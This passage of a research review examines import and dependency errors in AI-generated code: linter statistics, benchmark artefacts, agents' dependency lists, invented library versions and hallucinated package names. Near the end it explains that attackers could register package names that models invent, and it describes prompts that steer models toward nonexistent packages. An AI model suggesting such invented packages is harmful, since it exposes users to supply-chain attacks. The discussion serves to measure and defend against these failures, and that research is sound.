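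The table also sets an upper limit on the share of files with each kind of error, reached only if every error was in a different file. At most 9% of GPT-5's files had an unused import, and at most 10% had a missing one. The highest limits are 18%, for Mistral's unused imports and Llama 3's missing ones.

Some details differ between the two sets for no obvious reason. Missing imports outnumbered unused ones by seven to one in the first 100 files, but the two were about equally common in the 300 tasks. Deprecated imports went from the fourth most common error to the most common for four of the five models, although the paper's discussion still lists wrong paths as the most frequent error. Those two categories are hard to separate because a wrong path is often an outdated one. Together they make up 48% of the errors in the first set and between 50% and 63% in the second, depending on the model.

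### Unused imports in everyday conversations

*Developer-LLM Conversations* (Zhong, Zou and Adams, 2025) studied 587,568 conversations in which ChatGPT models wrote code, collected from a public chatbot service between April 2023 and July 2025. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to o1, so all of them are well behind those of late 2026. The researchers checked the code from the first answer in each conversation with a linter for its language.

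The linter Pylint reported an unused import in 9.4% of Python snippets. For Java, the linter PMD flagged an unnecessary import in 5.3% of snippets. Unnecessary imports include duplicates and imports of things that Java makes available anyway.

A linter can detect an unused import from the text of the file alone, so these are probably the most dependable figures in the study. They could still be too high, because someone may paste a snippet into a larger file that uses the import. They could also understate the problem, because the 9.4% is a share of all snippets, including those without imports. The rate among snippets with imports must be higher.

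Pylint also reported an undefined variable in 30.8% of the Python snippets and an import error in 20.8%. These figures are not the rates of missing and wrong imports, respectively.

### What the linters are counting

Suppose a user already has most of the link script and asks how to save the links for a spreadsheet program. A sensible answer is the last four lines of the script. Pylint reports both `csv` and `soup` as undefined in those lines, but only `csv` is a missing import. The user's file already contains the variable `soup`. Pylint would give the same message for a misspelled variable.

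Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *ReCatcher*, ran into this problem when they built a tool for comparing two versions of a model. They had planned separate tests for missing imports and undeclared variables, but merged them because Pylint could not tell the two apart. The 30.8% is therefore an upper limit on the share of snippets with a missing import that Pylint could detect, and the true share could be far lower.

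Pylint reports an import error when it can't find a module on the machine where it is running. On a computer without `requests` and `beautifulsoup4`, it would report lines 4 and 5 of the link script, although both are correct. Zhong and colleagues don't describe installing the packages the snippets use, so the 20.8% probably includes many valid imports of packages that the test machine lacked.

In the same study, among conversations that stayed on one task for at least five turns, the share of Python snippets with an import error fell from 48.3% to 44.6%. The researchers suggest that the models were gradually adding missing imports. But adding an import cannot remove an import error, and it creates a new one if the package isn't installed. Added imports can fix undefined variables, yet the share of snippets with those rose from 23.5% to 32.8%, possibly because later answers were more often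 fragments that relied on earlier ones.

The figure for C++ has the same problem. The study reports missing include headers in 41.1% of snippets, but this is almost no evidence of how often models forget an include. The figure is based on a message that the tool Cppcheck gives when code includes a system header and the tool can't find the header's file. Cppcheck classes the message as information and, according to the message, doesn't need the standard headers to work properly.

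In C#, 49.2% of snippets used a type or namespace that the compiler could not find. The cause could be a missing `using` line (C#'s counterpart to an import), a package that wasn't installed, or a class in another part of the user's project.

### When the benchmark supplies the imports

Benchmarks avoid the problem of fragments, because the model has to produce code that runs. But they often provide some of the imports themselves.

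Many HumanEval problems give the model `from typing import List`, the first line of the function and a description of what it should do, so the model only has to write the rest. The import is correct because the benchmark's creators wrote it. If a model returns the function without repeating the import, the omission will look like an error.

This may explain an odd result from Abbassi and colleagues. On an extended version of HumanEval, their merged test flagged GPT-4o's code more often than the older GPT-3.5-turbo's, by 10.7% of tasks, even though GPT-4o solved 4.2% more of the tasks. The test flagged the smaller GPT-4o-mini less often than GPT-4o, by 10.6% of tasks, which is roughly the level of GPT-3.5-turbo. A difference in how the models format their answers would explain this more naturally than a sudden loss of ability to write imports.

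The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo was much larger, at 51.6%, on BigCodeBench, whose tasks use 139 libraries. GPT-4o also solved 12.2% fewer of these tasks, which the researchers think was partly due to the missing names. But most of the newly flagged code either ran anyway or belonged to tasks that GPT-3.5-turbo had also failed.

LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, goes further than HumanEval by putting a long block of standard-library imports in front of each solution before running it. A program that uses `List` or `math` without importing it can therefore pass every test.

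*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) is a static analysis of 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for LiveCodeBench problems, using Pylint and two other tools. It reports only totals for Pylint's broad categories, so it gives no rate for unused or missing imports. But its results suggest that some programs relied on imports in the test code. Among the programs that passed all tests on medium-difficulty problems, Claude Opus 4's averaged 0.64 Pylint errors each and OpenAI's o3's averaged 0.06. Pylint's error category is for definite mistakes, which should often have stopped a program from running. If the errors were undefined names that the test code happened to define, that would explain how the programs passed.

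Pylint's broad message categories can't be used to count import problems. Pylint classes unused imports as warnings, but one model, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, had between 83 and 95 warnings per 100 lines of code. Import statements don't take up that much of a program, so a more likely source is the indentation warning, which Pylint repeats on every affected line.

### Import errors while an agent is working

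*No More Import Errors* cites a finding that import errors made up 23% of the errors of eight coding agents, more than any other kind. The counts come from *Beyond Final Code* (Chen, Ma and Jiang, 2025), which collected the error messages from 3,977 attempts to fix 500 real problems in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent that runs its own code finds a bad import quickly, so these errors are easy to record, but it is less clear what the records measure.

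Python raises a `ModuleNotFoundError` when it can't find a module, and usually an `ImportError` when it finds the module but not the requested name inside it. Of the 6,627 errors in the paper's list of 32 common types, 1,053 were the first kind and 462 were the second. Together, these 1,515 errors make up 23% of the total.

A forgotten import is not among them because it causes a `NameError`, as in the link script without line 1. There were 256 `NameError`s, or 4% of the errors, including those caused by misspelled or undefined variables.

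The 23% includes errors unrelated to the imports an agent wrote. For example, Python would raise the same `ModuleNotFoundError` if an agent ran a project's existing tests on a machine that lacks one of the project's packages. Chen and colleagues describe these errors as a sign that agents have trouble understanding or setting up the environment. The share also can't be converted into a rate per file or per import, because an agent that runs the same broken script ten times produces ten errors.

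Only 14% of the 785 distinct `ModuleNotFoundError` messages appeared again in the same attempt, compared with 34% of syntax errors. Agents solved 54.6% of the problems when they met at least one error of any kind and 54.4% when they met none, but attempts with more than ten errors succeeded much less often.

*No More Import Errors* correctly reports that import errors persisted into the final solutions of all eight agents, but this was rare in the original data. A `ModuleNotFoundError` from the working phase recurred in the final tests nine times in almost 4,000 attempts, and all nine cases were in two of the 500 problems. When eight different agents fail in the same way on the same problem, the test environment is at least as likely a cause as the imports they wrote.

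The eight agents date from October 2024 to January 2025. In more recent experiments, reported in *No More Import Errors*, GPT-5.2 wrote Java tests meant to reproduce known bugs. In 18 of 103 tasks, the test imported something that did not exist in the project's environment, compared with 22 for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Such tests have to import the project's own classes, which a model can't reliably locate without seeing the project. Like the wrong paths in LangChain, these errors come from missing information, and an agent could avoid many of them by looking through the project's folders first.

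### Do models do worse than people?

Zhong and colleagues compare the 9.4% of model-written snippets that have unused imports with a figure of 24.1% for human code, taken from an earlier study of Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix code with its output). The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24.1% is a share of all warnings, not of notebooks. If every notebook had exactly one warning, 24.1% of notebooks would have an unused import, but if each had ten, most of them could.

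We can at least compare the mix of problems in the two sets of figures. In the notebooks, unused imports made up 24.1% of warnings, slightly more than the 21.1% for the other frequent warning, which flags reusing a name from outside a function. In the models' snippets, the two were about equally common (9.4% and 9.9% of snippets). Unused imports are therefore among the most common warnings in both kinds of code, which fits the idea that people leave them behind when they edit and that models learn from the resulting files.

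Other comparisons include imports only as part of a broader measure. *SWE-CI* (2026) comes closest to a like-for-like comparison. It compared models' solutions with human ones for the same problems in existing projects, looking only at problems that the models had solved. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than people on the overall Pylint score, which covers unused imports along with matters such as naming and line length. All 20 did worse on a measure of how easy the code is to maintain. The Pylint result is weak evidence against the idea that models leave more unused imports than people do.

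*Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) checked code with a tool called SonarQube and also found fewer problems in model-written code than in human code. One of its examples is a program that begins with `from itertools import *` and never uses the module. But the rule that SonarQube applied flags the asterisk, which imports everything in the module at once, whether or not the program uses the module.

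Sonar, which makes SonarQube, tested five models on 4,442 Java tasks in *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler, 2025). The study has no human code for comparison, but it suggests that models leave less unused code as they improve. Dead, unused or redundant code made up 15% to 43% of each model's style and structure problems. That works out to about 2.7 cases per 1,000 lines for Claude Sonnet 4, which passed the most tests, and about 12.8 for OpenCoder-8B, which passed the fewest. Among the other three models, those that passed more tests also had lower rates. However, the category covers much more than imports, and the stronger models wrote longer programs, which lowers the rate per line. Per task, the rates are closer, at about 0.22 cases for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.35 for OpenCoder-8B.

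In a fair comparison, people and models would write complete files for the same tasks, with the same package versions installed. The researchers would check whether an import would fix each undefined name, and report missing, unused and wrong imports separately, per file and per import. Majdoub and colleagues had a human-written program for each of their 100 tasks, but used these programs only as a reference for judging the models' code. Annotating the human programs in the same way would have given a first comparison, at least for published code.

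Published code is also a finished product. By the time someone uploads a file, an editor may have flagged missing imports, a linter may have removed unused ones, and the author has probably run the program at least once. A model that answers in a single pass gets none of this help. Researchers would therefore need to compare a model's single pass with a person's first draft, typed without an editor's warnings, and an agent's final file with a person's final file. Keystroke recordings like those in the student studies could supply the human drafts.

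## Do the dependency lists that models write match the code?

Coding agents usually list every package their code imports. In one test of 300 projects, 13 dependency lists left out at least one. Version errors are more common. When models put a version next to each Python import, about one in ten library mentions had a version that never existed. Models also make mistakes in dependency lists when the code is already finished, so writing the list first can't be the only cause.

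### Deriving the list from finished code

Anyone who has the finished code can work out most of the list mechanically. Suppose the author of the link script switches to lxml, a faster parser, by changing one word in line 8:

```python
soup = BeautifulSoup(page.text, "lxml")
```

The imports stay the same, and the derivation takes four steps.

1. Parse the imports. The header names `csv`, `time`, `requests` and `bs4`.
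2. Drop the standard library and the project's own files. This leaves `requests` and `bs4`.
3. Map each module name to a package name. `requests` stays as it is, and `bs4` becomes `beautifulsoup4`.
4. Choose versions. If the list gives none, pip normally installs the newest release that fits.

The result is the same two-line list as before, but now the script stops at line 8 on a clean machine, because `beautifulsoup4` does not install lxml automatically. lxml doesn't appear in any import statement, so step 1 can't find it. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025) also lists it among the packages that agents often omit from Python projects.

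Step 2 depends on the Python version. `distutils` was part of the standard library until Python 3.12, so code that imports it may need an extra package on that version or later. Step 3 requires knowledge that isn't in the code, and so does step 4, because import statements don't include the package version the author had in mind.

An unused import also affects the list. The leftover `import time` is harmless, but if that line imported a package that has to be installed, the script would still need the package, because Python runs every import it reaches. *PyTrim* (2025), a tool for removing unneeded dependencies, counts such a package as unused, but removing it safely means deleting the import as well.

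Some programs also need software that pip can't install. *HerAgent* (2026) describes a project that had the Python package `sounddevice` but failed to import it because the machine lacked the audio library PortAudio.

### Why the list is harder to write first

A model that writes the list before the code has to predict the outcome of all four steps. For the link script, it would even have to predict that its code will use the lxml parser.

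A model may also have to predict indirect dependencies, the packages that other packages need. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) describes a list that contains only `pandas`, for which pip installs five more packages, including `numpy` and `six`. An installer normally finds these by itself. But if a user asks for exact versions of everything, the model has to name the indirect packages and choose versions that work together. An installer reads the requirements of each release from the registry, but a model without access to it has to rely on memory.

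Python's standard for inline script metadata, PEP 723, lets an author put the list in the script itself:

```python
# /// script
# requires-python = ">=3.12"
# dependencies = [
#   "requests",
#   "beautifulsoup4",
#   "lxml",
# ]
# ///
```

Tools such as uv read this block, install the packages and run the script. If the block is at the top, a model has to write `beautifulsoup4` before `bs4`, and both before any code that searches the page. The standard doesn't require that position, so a model could also write the block last.

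Vangala and Malik's results suggest that a request does little to determine which packages a model will choose. They gave the agent Claude Code the same 50 tasks in three separate conversations, in each of four languages. It never listed the same packages all three times for any task. In Python, two lists for the same task shared on average 11% of the packages that appeared in either. The prompt asked for indirect dependencies too, so one different choice of library could change several entries. A list that suits one version of a program may therefore be useless for another.

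### When the import and the package have different names

*How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* shows the result of skipping the mapping in step 3. The researchers gave 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow to six models from 2024. They looked up the first part of each imported name in the standard library, then on PyPI. Of 87 distinct names, 36 were in the standard library, 47 were on PyPI, and four (4.6%) were in neither.

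Three of the four, `cv2`, `dateutil` and `yaml`, were correct imports from the packages `opencv-python`, `python-dateutil` and `PyYAML`. The fourth was `client`, a module inside a larger package, which Llama 3.1 imported without naming the package. The 4.6% therefore mostly measures how often module names fail when looked up as package names, and is a poor measure of the code's quality.

It also understates how often the names differ, because the lookup accepted any package with a matching name. For example, PyPI has a deprecated package called `sklearn`, which is not the `scikit-learn` library that the import refers to. The lookup also accepted `myapp`, a placeholder the models had used, because someone had published a test package under that name.

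The three mismatched names came up 24 times in the models' answers, and only five of those answers told the user what to install.

Tools that derive lists from code usually include a table of such names. The table in pipreqs, which generates `requirements.txt` from a project's imports, covers 1,157 packages. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, used it to process ten models' answers to 1,000 Stack Overflow tasks. For 241 of 26,691 library mentions, they still could not find the resulting package name on PyPI, as with `bio` for `biopython`. The models wrote only import statements in these answers and the researchers' software supplied the package names, so many of the 241 cases probably come from gaps in the table.

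### Invented and incompatible versions

Wang and colleagues were mainly interested in library versions. They asked models to give these either in a comment after each import, such as `import requests # version==2.31.0`, or in a separate `requirements.txt`. GPT-5.4 gave a version for 95% of libraries in the comments but only 6% in the separate list, although both prompts asked for versions.

In the comment format, 2,757 library mentions, or 10%, had a plausible-looking version that the researchers classed as never released. Several models wrote `4.8.0` for `opencv-python`, whose real versions have a fourth part, as in `4.8.0.76`. The 10% is a share of all mentions, including those where the model gave no version and the researchers filled in the latest one. The share was closer to 14% among the versions that models wrote themselves, judging by the counts in the paper.

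Real versions can also fail to install. In the comment format, the number of tasks where installation failed ranged from 124 of 1,000 for GPT-5.4 to 472 for Qwen3-235B. The most common reason was that two of the chosen versions needed incompatible versions of a third package. Other versions were too old for the test machine. The typical version in a model's answers was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training data ended, and some of these releases needed `distutils`, which Python 3.12 lacks. On a second benchmark, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's answers installed and passed an automatic check for library misuse under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under 3.12.

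To test whether the versions caused the failures, the researchers kept the code the same and replaced a failing version with one of up to three releases before or after it. This fixed the installation in 17% to 55% of the cases they tried, depending on the model. But versions don't explain every failure. GPT-5.4's separate lists rarely included a version, and installation still failed for 129 tasks, slightly more than with the comments. Three quarters of the tasks date from 2020 to 2022, so some of their libraries may have no version that installs on Python 3.12.

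Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, found invented versions in another kind of file, the configuration files for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically. These files name plugins and their versions, as in `actions/checkout@v4.0.1`, and the build stops if a version doesn't exist. Li and Gao gave four models 20,010 requests for such files. The rate of nonexistent versions ranged from 2.22% for Llama-3.1-8b to 9.12% for GPT-4o-mini.

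These rates are hard to interpret because many of the plugins did not exist either, including 70% of those that GPT-4o-mini named. The paper does not state whether the 9.12% is a share of all plugins or only of the real ones. If it is a share of all plugins, GPT-4o-mini invented the version for about 31% of the real plugins it named. All four models are also much older than the ones Wang and colleagues tested.

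### Restoring a deleted dependency list

The benchmark *DI-BENCH* tests whether models can write a dependency list for finished code, without the added difficulty of writing the list first. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 581 existing projects in four languages, deleted the dependencies from their configuration files, and asked models to restore them from the code. They compared the results with the original lists and ran each project's own tests.

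The table shows results for GPT-4o, the best model tested, on the 387 smaller projects, when it could see all of the code. The last column shows how many projects passed after the researchers replaced the versions and other settings in the model's entries with the original ones.

| Language | Listed entries that were correct | Original entries that the model found | Projects that passed their tests | Passed with original versions and settings |
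|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 61.8% | 73.6% | 42.9% | 55.1% |
| JavaScript | 86.9% | 67.7% | 43.2% | 67.4% |
| Rust | 93.7% | 74.4% | 11.2% | 38.8% |
| C# | 59.9% | 39.4% | 13.5% | 15.6% |

GPT-4o missed about a quarter of the Python dependencies even though the code was complete. Python projects failed most often because a package that only the tests needed was missing. Invented packages and versions made up 0.8% to 4.8% of entries, and removing them raised the Python pass rate by only two percentage points.

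Versions and settings mattered more. Restoring them more than tripled the pass rate in Rust, where a dependency entry can also enable optional parts of a package.

The researchers also gave GPT-4o only the import lines. In Python, it found 74.9% of the original entries, about as many as with all the code, though fewer projects passed their tests (36.7%). The imports therefore seem to contain most of what a model can use to choose Python packages. In JavaScript, the share of entries it found fell from 67.7% with all the code to 46.7% with only the imports, possibly because the researchers extracted only `import` statements, while many JavaScript projects load modules with an older function called `require`.

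People also list packages they don't need, so the original lists are an imperfect standard. The project softlayer-python, an example in *PyTrim*, lists the package `prettytable` but does not use it. Some of GPT-4o's apparent omissions could likewise be packages that weren't needed. The models also date from 2024, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

### Installing projects from their own lists

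The most direct test is to install a project on a clean machine from its dependency list and run it. Vangala and colleagues did this with 300 projects that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini wrote from the same 100 prompts. Of these, 205 (68.3%) ran without changes. The rate was 89.2% for Python projects, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java.

Missing packages caused only 10 of the 95 failures. Bugs in the code caused 50, and another 14 projects ran but needed something like a database to be fully usable. Of the 13 projects with incomplete lists, 11 were in Python, so even in Python about nine in ten lists covered everything the code needed.

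Vangala and Malik's later study used 600 projects, one for each combination of three agents, four languages and 50 tasks. For the projects that eventually ran, they recorded which package files each program opened and compared these with the agent's first dependency list.

- In Python and Java, programs did not load about 5% of the packages on their lists. In JavaScript, the figure was about 49%.
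- The lists included on average 71% of the packages that Python programs loaded, and 65% in Java. In JavaScript, about 62% of the loaded packages were not on the list.

The missing 29% in Python is consistent with the earlier finding that few lists were incomplete. The first study counted packages that the code needed but the installer had not supplied, while the second counted everything the program loaded. Many of the missing packages were indirect dependencies, such as `six` and `python-dateutil`, which pip installs anyway. The agents still failed to follow the prompt, which asked for indirect dependencies with exact versions.

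The JavaScript average also combines very different results from different agents. Programs loaded 93% of the packages that Claude Code listed, 21% of those that Codex listed and 4% of those that Gemini listed. A single run can't show that a package is unnecessary, since the program may need it for an option that the run didn't use. The C++ figures are little help in identifying unneeded packages, because the compiler builds many C++ libraries into the program, so the program has no separate file to open.

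First-attempt success rates varied widely and differed from those in the earlier study. Gemini's Python projects had all run in 2025, but only 32% did in 2026. Claude Code's success rate in Java fell from 80% to 18%. The two studies used different tasks and agent versions, but the prompt may also be part of the reason, because listing exact versions of indirect dependencies creates more chances for a conflict. Projects with longer lists failed more often on the first attempt in Python, Java and C++, although harder tasks may also need longer lists.

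In C++, 28 of Claude Code's 32 first-attempt failures happened because it assumed that the machine already had a certain system library. It fixed all 28 after seeing the error messages.

People often don't list their dependencies at all. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study in which over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks did not document the packages they needed, and another in which only 25% of published files in the statistics language R ran on the first attempt. Neither study is a fair comparison with the agents, because the agents were prompted to make the project work on a clean machine.

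## How often do models invent package names, and where do the names come from?

Commercial models from 2023 and 2024 invented about 5% of the package names they gave, and open models about 20%. In a test from April 2026, five newer models invented between 3.6% and 5.0%. These rates depend heavily on the prompts and on what researchers count as a package name. Several explanations of where the names come from are plausible, but most are untested. Writing the import first can't be the whole cause, because models also invent names when someone just asks which package to use.

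### Sixteen models from 2023 and 2024

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) is the baseline for later work. The study tested 16 models on Python tasks and 14 of them on JavaScript tasks, and collected 576,000 code samples. About half of the tasks were questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. Llama 2 wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

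The researchers did not count imports, because module names can differ from package names. They collected package names in three ways:

- They searched the answers for `pip install` and `npm install` commands, which appeared in about 7% of them.
- They showed each model its own code and asked which packages the code needed.
- They showed each model the original task, without the code, and asked which packages would be useful.

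They then looked up the names in lists of every package on PyPI and npm as of January 10, 2024. Of the 2.23 million names the models gave, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. The average hallucination rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models. In Python, the rates ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo to 26.12% for CodeLlama 7B.

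These rates may overstate how often invented names appeared in the code itself. About 95% of the Python names came from the two questions, and the instructions required a reply to begin with a package name even if the code needed only the standard library, so a model with no package to name may have invented one. This would also explain why, in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and language, the rate was higher for the Stack Overflow questions, many of which need no package, than for the package-based tasks.

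An earlier blog post by the security researcher Bar Lanyado reported rates of 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4. Spracklen and colleagues got 5.76% and 4.05% for the same models.

### Five models from 2026

For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same tasks to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. In November, he looked up the suspicious names in the live registries on two days, using two methods for each registry. He also checked when each existing package had first appeared, so a name still counted as invented if someone registered it after the model wrote it. This happened with about 1% of the names.

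| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name | Python mentions | JavaScript mentions | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 1.97% |
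| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented package names per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it returned no usable code for almost a third of the tasks. All five models are older than the leading models of late 2026.

The rates per mention are close to those of the commercial models in the earlier study, but the two studies collected names differently. Churilov took them from the imports and install commands in each answer and asked no further questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave about 30,000 names for almost 40,000 tasks, while GPT-4 Turbo gave about 76,000 for 19,200 Python tasks in the earlier study. The similar rates therefore don't show whether models have improved. The newer models may also have seen the tasks in training, since Spracklen and colleagues published them in January 2025.

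DeepSeek V3.2, the one open model in Churilov's test, did about as well as the commercial ones. Small open models still do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to recommend packages in four programming languages. Hallucination rates ranged from 16.1% for Mistral 7B to 47.9% for a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

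All five models Churilov tested invented a larger share of package names in Python than in JavaScript. The earlier study found the opposite, with averages of 15.8% in Python and 21.3% in JavaScript. Churilov suggests that newer models have learned npm's naming conventions better than Python's more varied ones.

However, models from 2024 had already done worse in Python than in JavaScript in *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025). The study tested 11 models and measured the share of answers whose code imported at least one invented package. The average was 23% in Python, 15% in JavaScript and 25% in Rust, and nine of the 11 models did worse in Python than in JavaScript. Krishna and colleagues read the imports in the code, as Churilov did, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked models for package names. This difference in method may explain the reversal better than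 the models' age does.

Invented names are common enough for developers to notice. *No More Import Errors* reports that 45.1% of 13,648 respondents in the 2026 Stack Overflow Developer Survey chose "Hallucinated package/config" among the mistakes they had lost the most time to, making it the fourth most common choice. The survey had 30,903 respondents, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), so fewer than half answered this question. The option also covers invented configuration settings, and the figure is a share of developers, so it can't be compared with a rate per package or per model answer.

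### Do the same names come back?

To find out whether invented names were random errors, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each ten more times. The model repeated the invented name all ten times in 43% of cases and never repeated it in 39%. In the other 18%, it repeated the name in some runs but not all.

The 43% may be partly due to the temperature setting, which controls how randomly the software picks the next token. In the main experiment, the researchers asked for package names at a temperature of 0.01, which makes a model give nearly the same reply every time. If they also used this setting for the repeats, people using a chatbot at normal settings would see more variation.

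Other tests also suggest that an invented name is often the model's first choice. Excluding unlikely tokens should remove errors that come from an unlucky pick, but when the researchers tried it, the hallucination rate rose slightly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 made little difference for the OpenAI models. Randomness dominated only at very high temperatures, where the open models produced more invented names than real ones.

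Different models mostly invent different names, but a small group of shared names comes up far more often than the rest. In the 2024 study, 81% of the distinct names came from only one of the 16 models. Churilov found 2,282 distinct names across five models, and on average two models had 22% of their combined names in common. The five models had 104 names in common, 88 in Python and 16 in JavaScript. These are less than 5% of the distinct names, but they account for 42% of the times that a model gave an invented name (2,699 of 6,363).

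### What counts as an invented name?

A checker that looks for imported names only on PyPI can report invented packages in a correct program. If a script imports `os`, `json` and `requests`, the checker would report two of the three names as invented, because `os` and `json` belong to the standard library and aren't on PyPI.

Djire and colleagues found that wrongly counting standard-library modules as inventions raised the average Python rate in their data from 24.7% to 32.3%. The largest increase was 9.4 percentage points, in a test where the models reviewed and revised their own lists. The 24.7% rate treats standard-library modules as valid recommendations, and leaving them out of the count altogether would raise it to about 27%.

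They argue that earlier studies inflated their rates in this way. Churilov found no standard-library modules among his suspicious names and concludes that they don't affect his results. Both claims can be right. Python programs import modules such as `os` and `json` all the time, so an earlier step in Churilov's process must have removed or accepted them. He had originally checked names against the package lists that Spracklen and colleagues published, which is some evidence that the lists, or the code used with them, already accounted for the standard library. If so, the baseline isn't inflated either, but Spracklen and colleagues don't describe such a step in their paper.

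Churilov did find other errors in his original count. It had 1,394 mentions of invented packages for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 296 of them, about a fifth, did not hold up:

- 189 were correct imports whose module name differs from the package name.
- 51 were real packages that the outdated package lists did not include.
- 44 were names that no registry would accept.
- The other 12 were names whose status he could not settle and a spelling variant of a real package.

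He removed a module name only if it never appeared in an install command. `import cv2` is correct, but `pip install cv2` tells pip to fetch a package called `cv2` from PyPI, and an attacker could exploit that if the name were unregistered.

Churilov used the pipreqs table described earlier to recognize module names, so correct imports of packages missing from the table can still be counted as invented. He applied this correction only to Python, where module and package names often differ, so the remaining errors may explain part of Python's higher rate.

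JavaScript has a few such cases too. Four of the 16 JavaScript names that all five models invented begin with `@ember/`, and they account for 148 of the 209 mentions of those 16 names. In an application built with the Ember framework, `import Service from "@ember/service"` is correct because the framework supplies the module. It would be an error only if someone tried to install `@ember/service` as a package. Churilov doesn't report how many of the 148 mentions were install commands.

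The rate also depends on whether a study counts names or answers. If a model invents 5% of its names independently of each other and every answer has four names, about 19% of answers contain an invention. If half of the answers need no packages, this falls to about 9%. Krishna and colleagues report rates per answer, so their results can't be compared directly with the rates per mention in the other studies. Their definition is also broader, since it includes packages that someone registered after the model's training data ended.

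### Near misses and blends

Some invented names may be real names that the model reproduces with errors. Spracklen and colleagues measured how many single-character changes it would take to turn each of 76,489 invented Python names into the nearest real one. It took one or two changes for 13.4% of the names, three to five for 37.9%, and six or more for 48.6%. They conclude that most invented names are not simple misspellings.

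This measure can miss a close relationship. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the following line for one of Churilov's tasks:

```javascript
const { JaegerExporter } = require('@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger');
```

The package does not exist. The class `JaegerExporter` is in `@opentelemetry/exporter-jaeger`, and `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-otlp-http` is another real package. The invented name looks like a blend of the two, or the second package's naming pattern applied to the first. It is six characters away from the real name, so it would fall in the most distant group by the researchers' measure.

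A short distance can also be a coincidence. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 (52%) are one character away from a registered package. A distance of two matched 81, but he rejected that threshold because PyPI and npm together have about 5 million names, so many strings are that close to one by chance. The 52% at a distance of one is still much larger than the 13.4% that the earlier study found at a distance of one or two. Names that several models invent may be mostly near misses, and less arbitrary than those that only one model invents.

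Neither study counts how many invented names combine parts of real ones. Someone could estimate this by splitting the invented names at their hyphens and checking how often the parts occur in the names of real packages for the same kind of task.

### Names from other languages and deleted packages

A model may also recommend a package from the wrong language. Of the invented Python names, 6,705 (8.8%) were real JavaScript packages on npm, while only 293 matched R packages and 181 matched Rust packages. Spracklen and colleagues conclude that JavaScript is the only significant source of this confusion.

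But npm is also by far the largest of these registries. In January 2025 it had about 3.4 million packages, compared with about 600,000 on PyPI and about 170,000 on Rust's registry, so a made-up name is more likely to match an npm package by chance. Krishna and colleagues give the same explanation for why their models seemed to invent fewer packages in JavaScript. Because of these chance matches, the 8.8% is an upper limit on the share of names that models took unchanged from JavaScript. To estimate how often such matches occur, one could generate names of similar length and style and count how many exist on npm.

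Models appear to have learned few of the invented names from real packages that were later removed. Spracklen and colleagues listed 12,871 packages that PyPI had offered between 2020 and 2022 and later removed, and only 133 of the invented names (0.17%) were on the list.

### Informal names and naming rules

Churilov suggests two reasons why models from different companies invent the same names. One is that the companies train their models on similar public text, including tutorials and forum posts that often refer to a package by its module name or an informal name. The other is that models apply a naming convention too widely, which may be why they treat `@ember/service` as a package to install.

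One of his examples fits the first explanation. When asked for a tool that draws a diagram of a database, Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned `sql2dbml`, a real command, but gave its package as `@dbml/sql-to-dbml`, which does not exist. The command comes with `@dbml/cli`. Someone who knew the tool only from usage instructions could easily make the same mistake.

DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the largest overlap of any two models, sharing 34% of their combined invented names. He notes that this could come from shared training data or from similar ways of making up names. He didn't test either explanation, and he says his data can't distinguish them.

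Some of the shared names could also come from the prompts. All five models received the same tasks, and Llama 2 had written about half of them from package descriptions. One of these tasks is to limit requests to a Flask web application "using the 'limiter' library", although the usual package is Flask-Limiter. A prompt like this gives every model the same misleading name. Hallucination rates in Churilov's test were about twice as high for the tasks Llama 2 wrote as for the Stack Overflow questions, which is consistent with this explanation, but the Llama 2 tasks may also involve more specialized packages. Checking how many of the 104 shared names appear in the prompts would help settle this.

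### Prompts that assume a package exists

Krishna and colleagues distinguish natural hallucinations, where the model invents the package name, from induced ones, where the prompt asks for a nonexistent package and the model uses it. Induced hallucinations were almost twice as common, though the researchers made far fewer attempts to produce them. Djire and colleagues report that adding made-up package names to prompts raised the hallucination rate by up to 45 percentage points.

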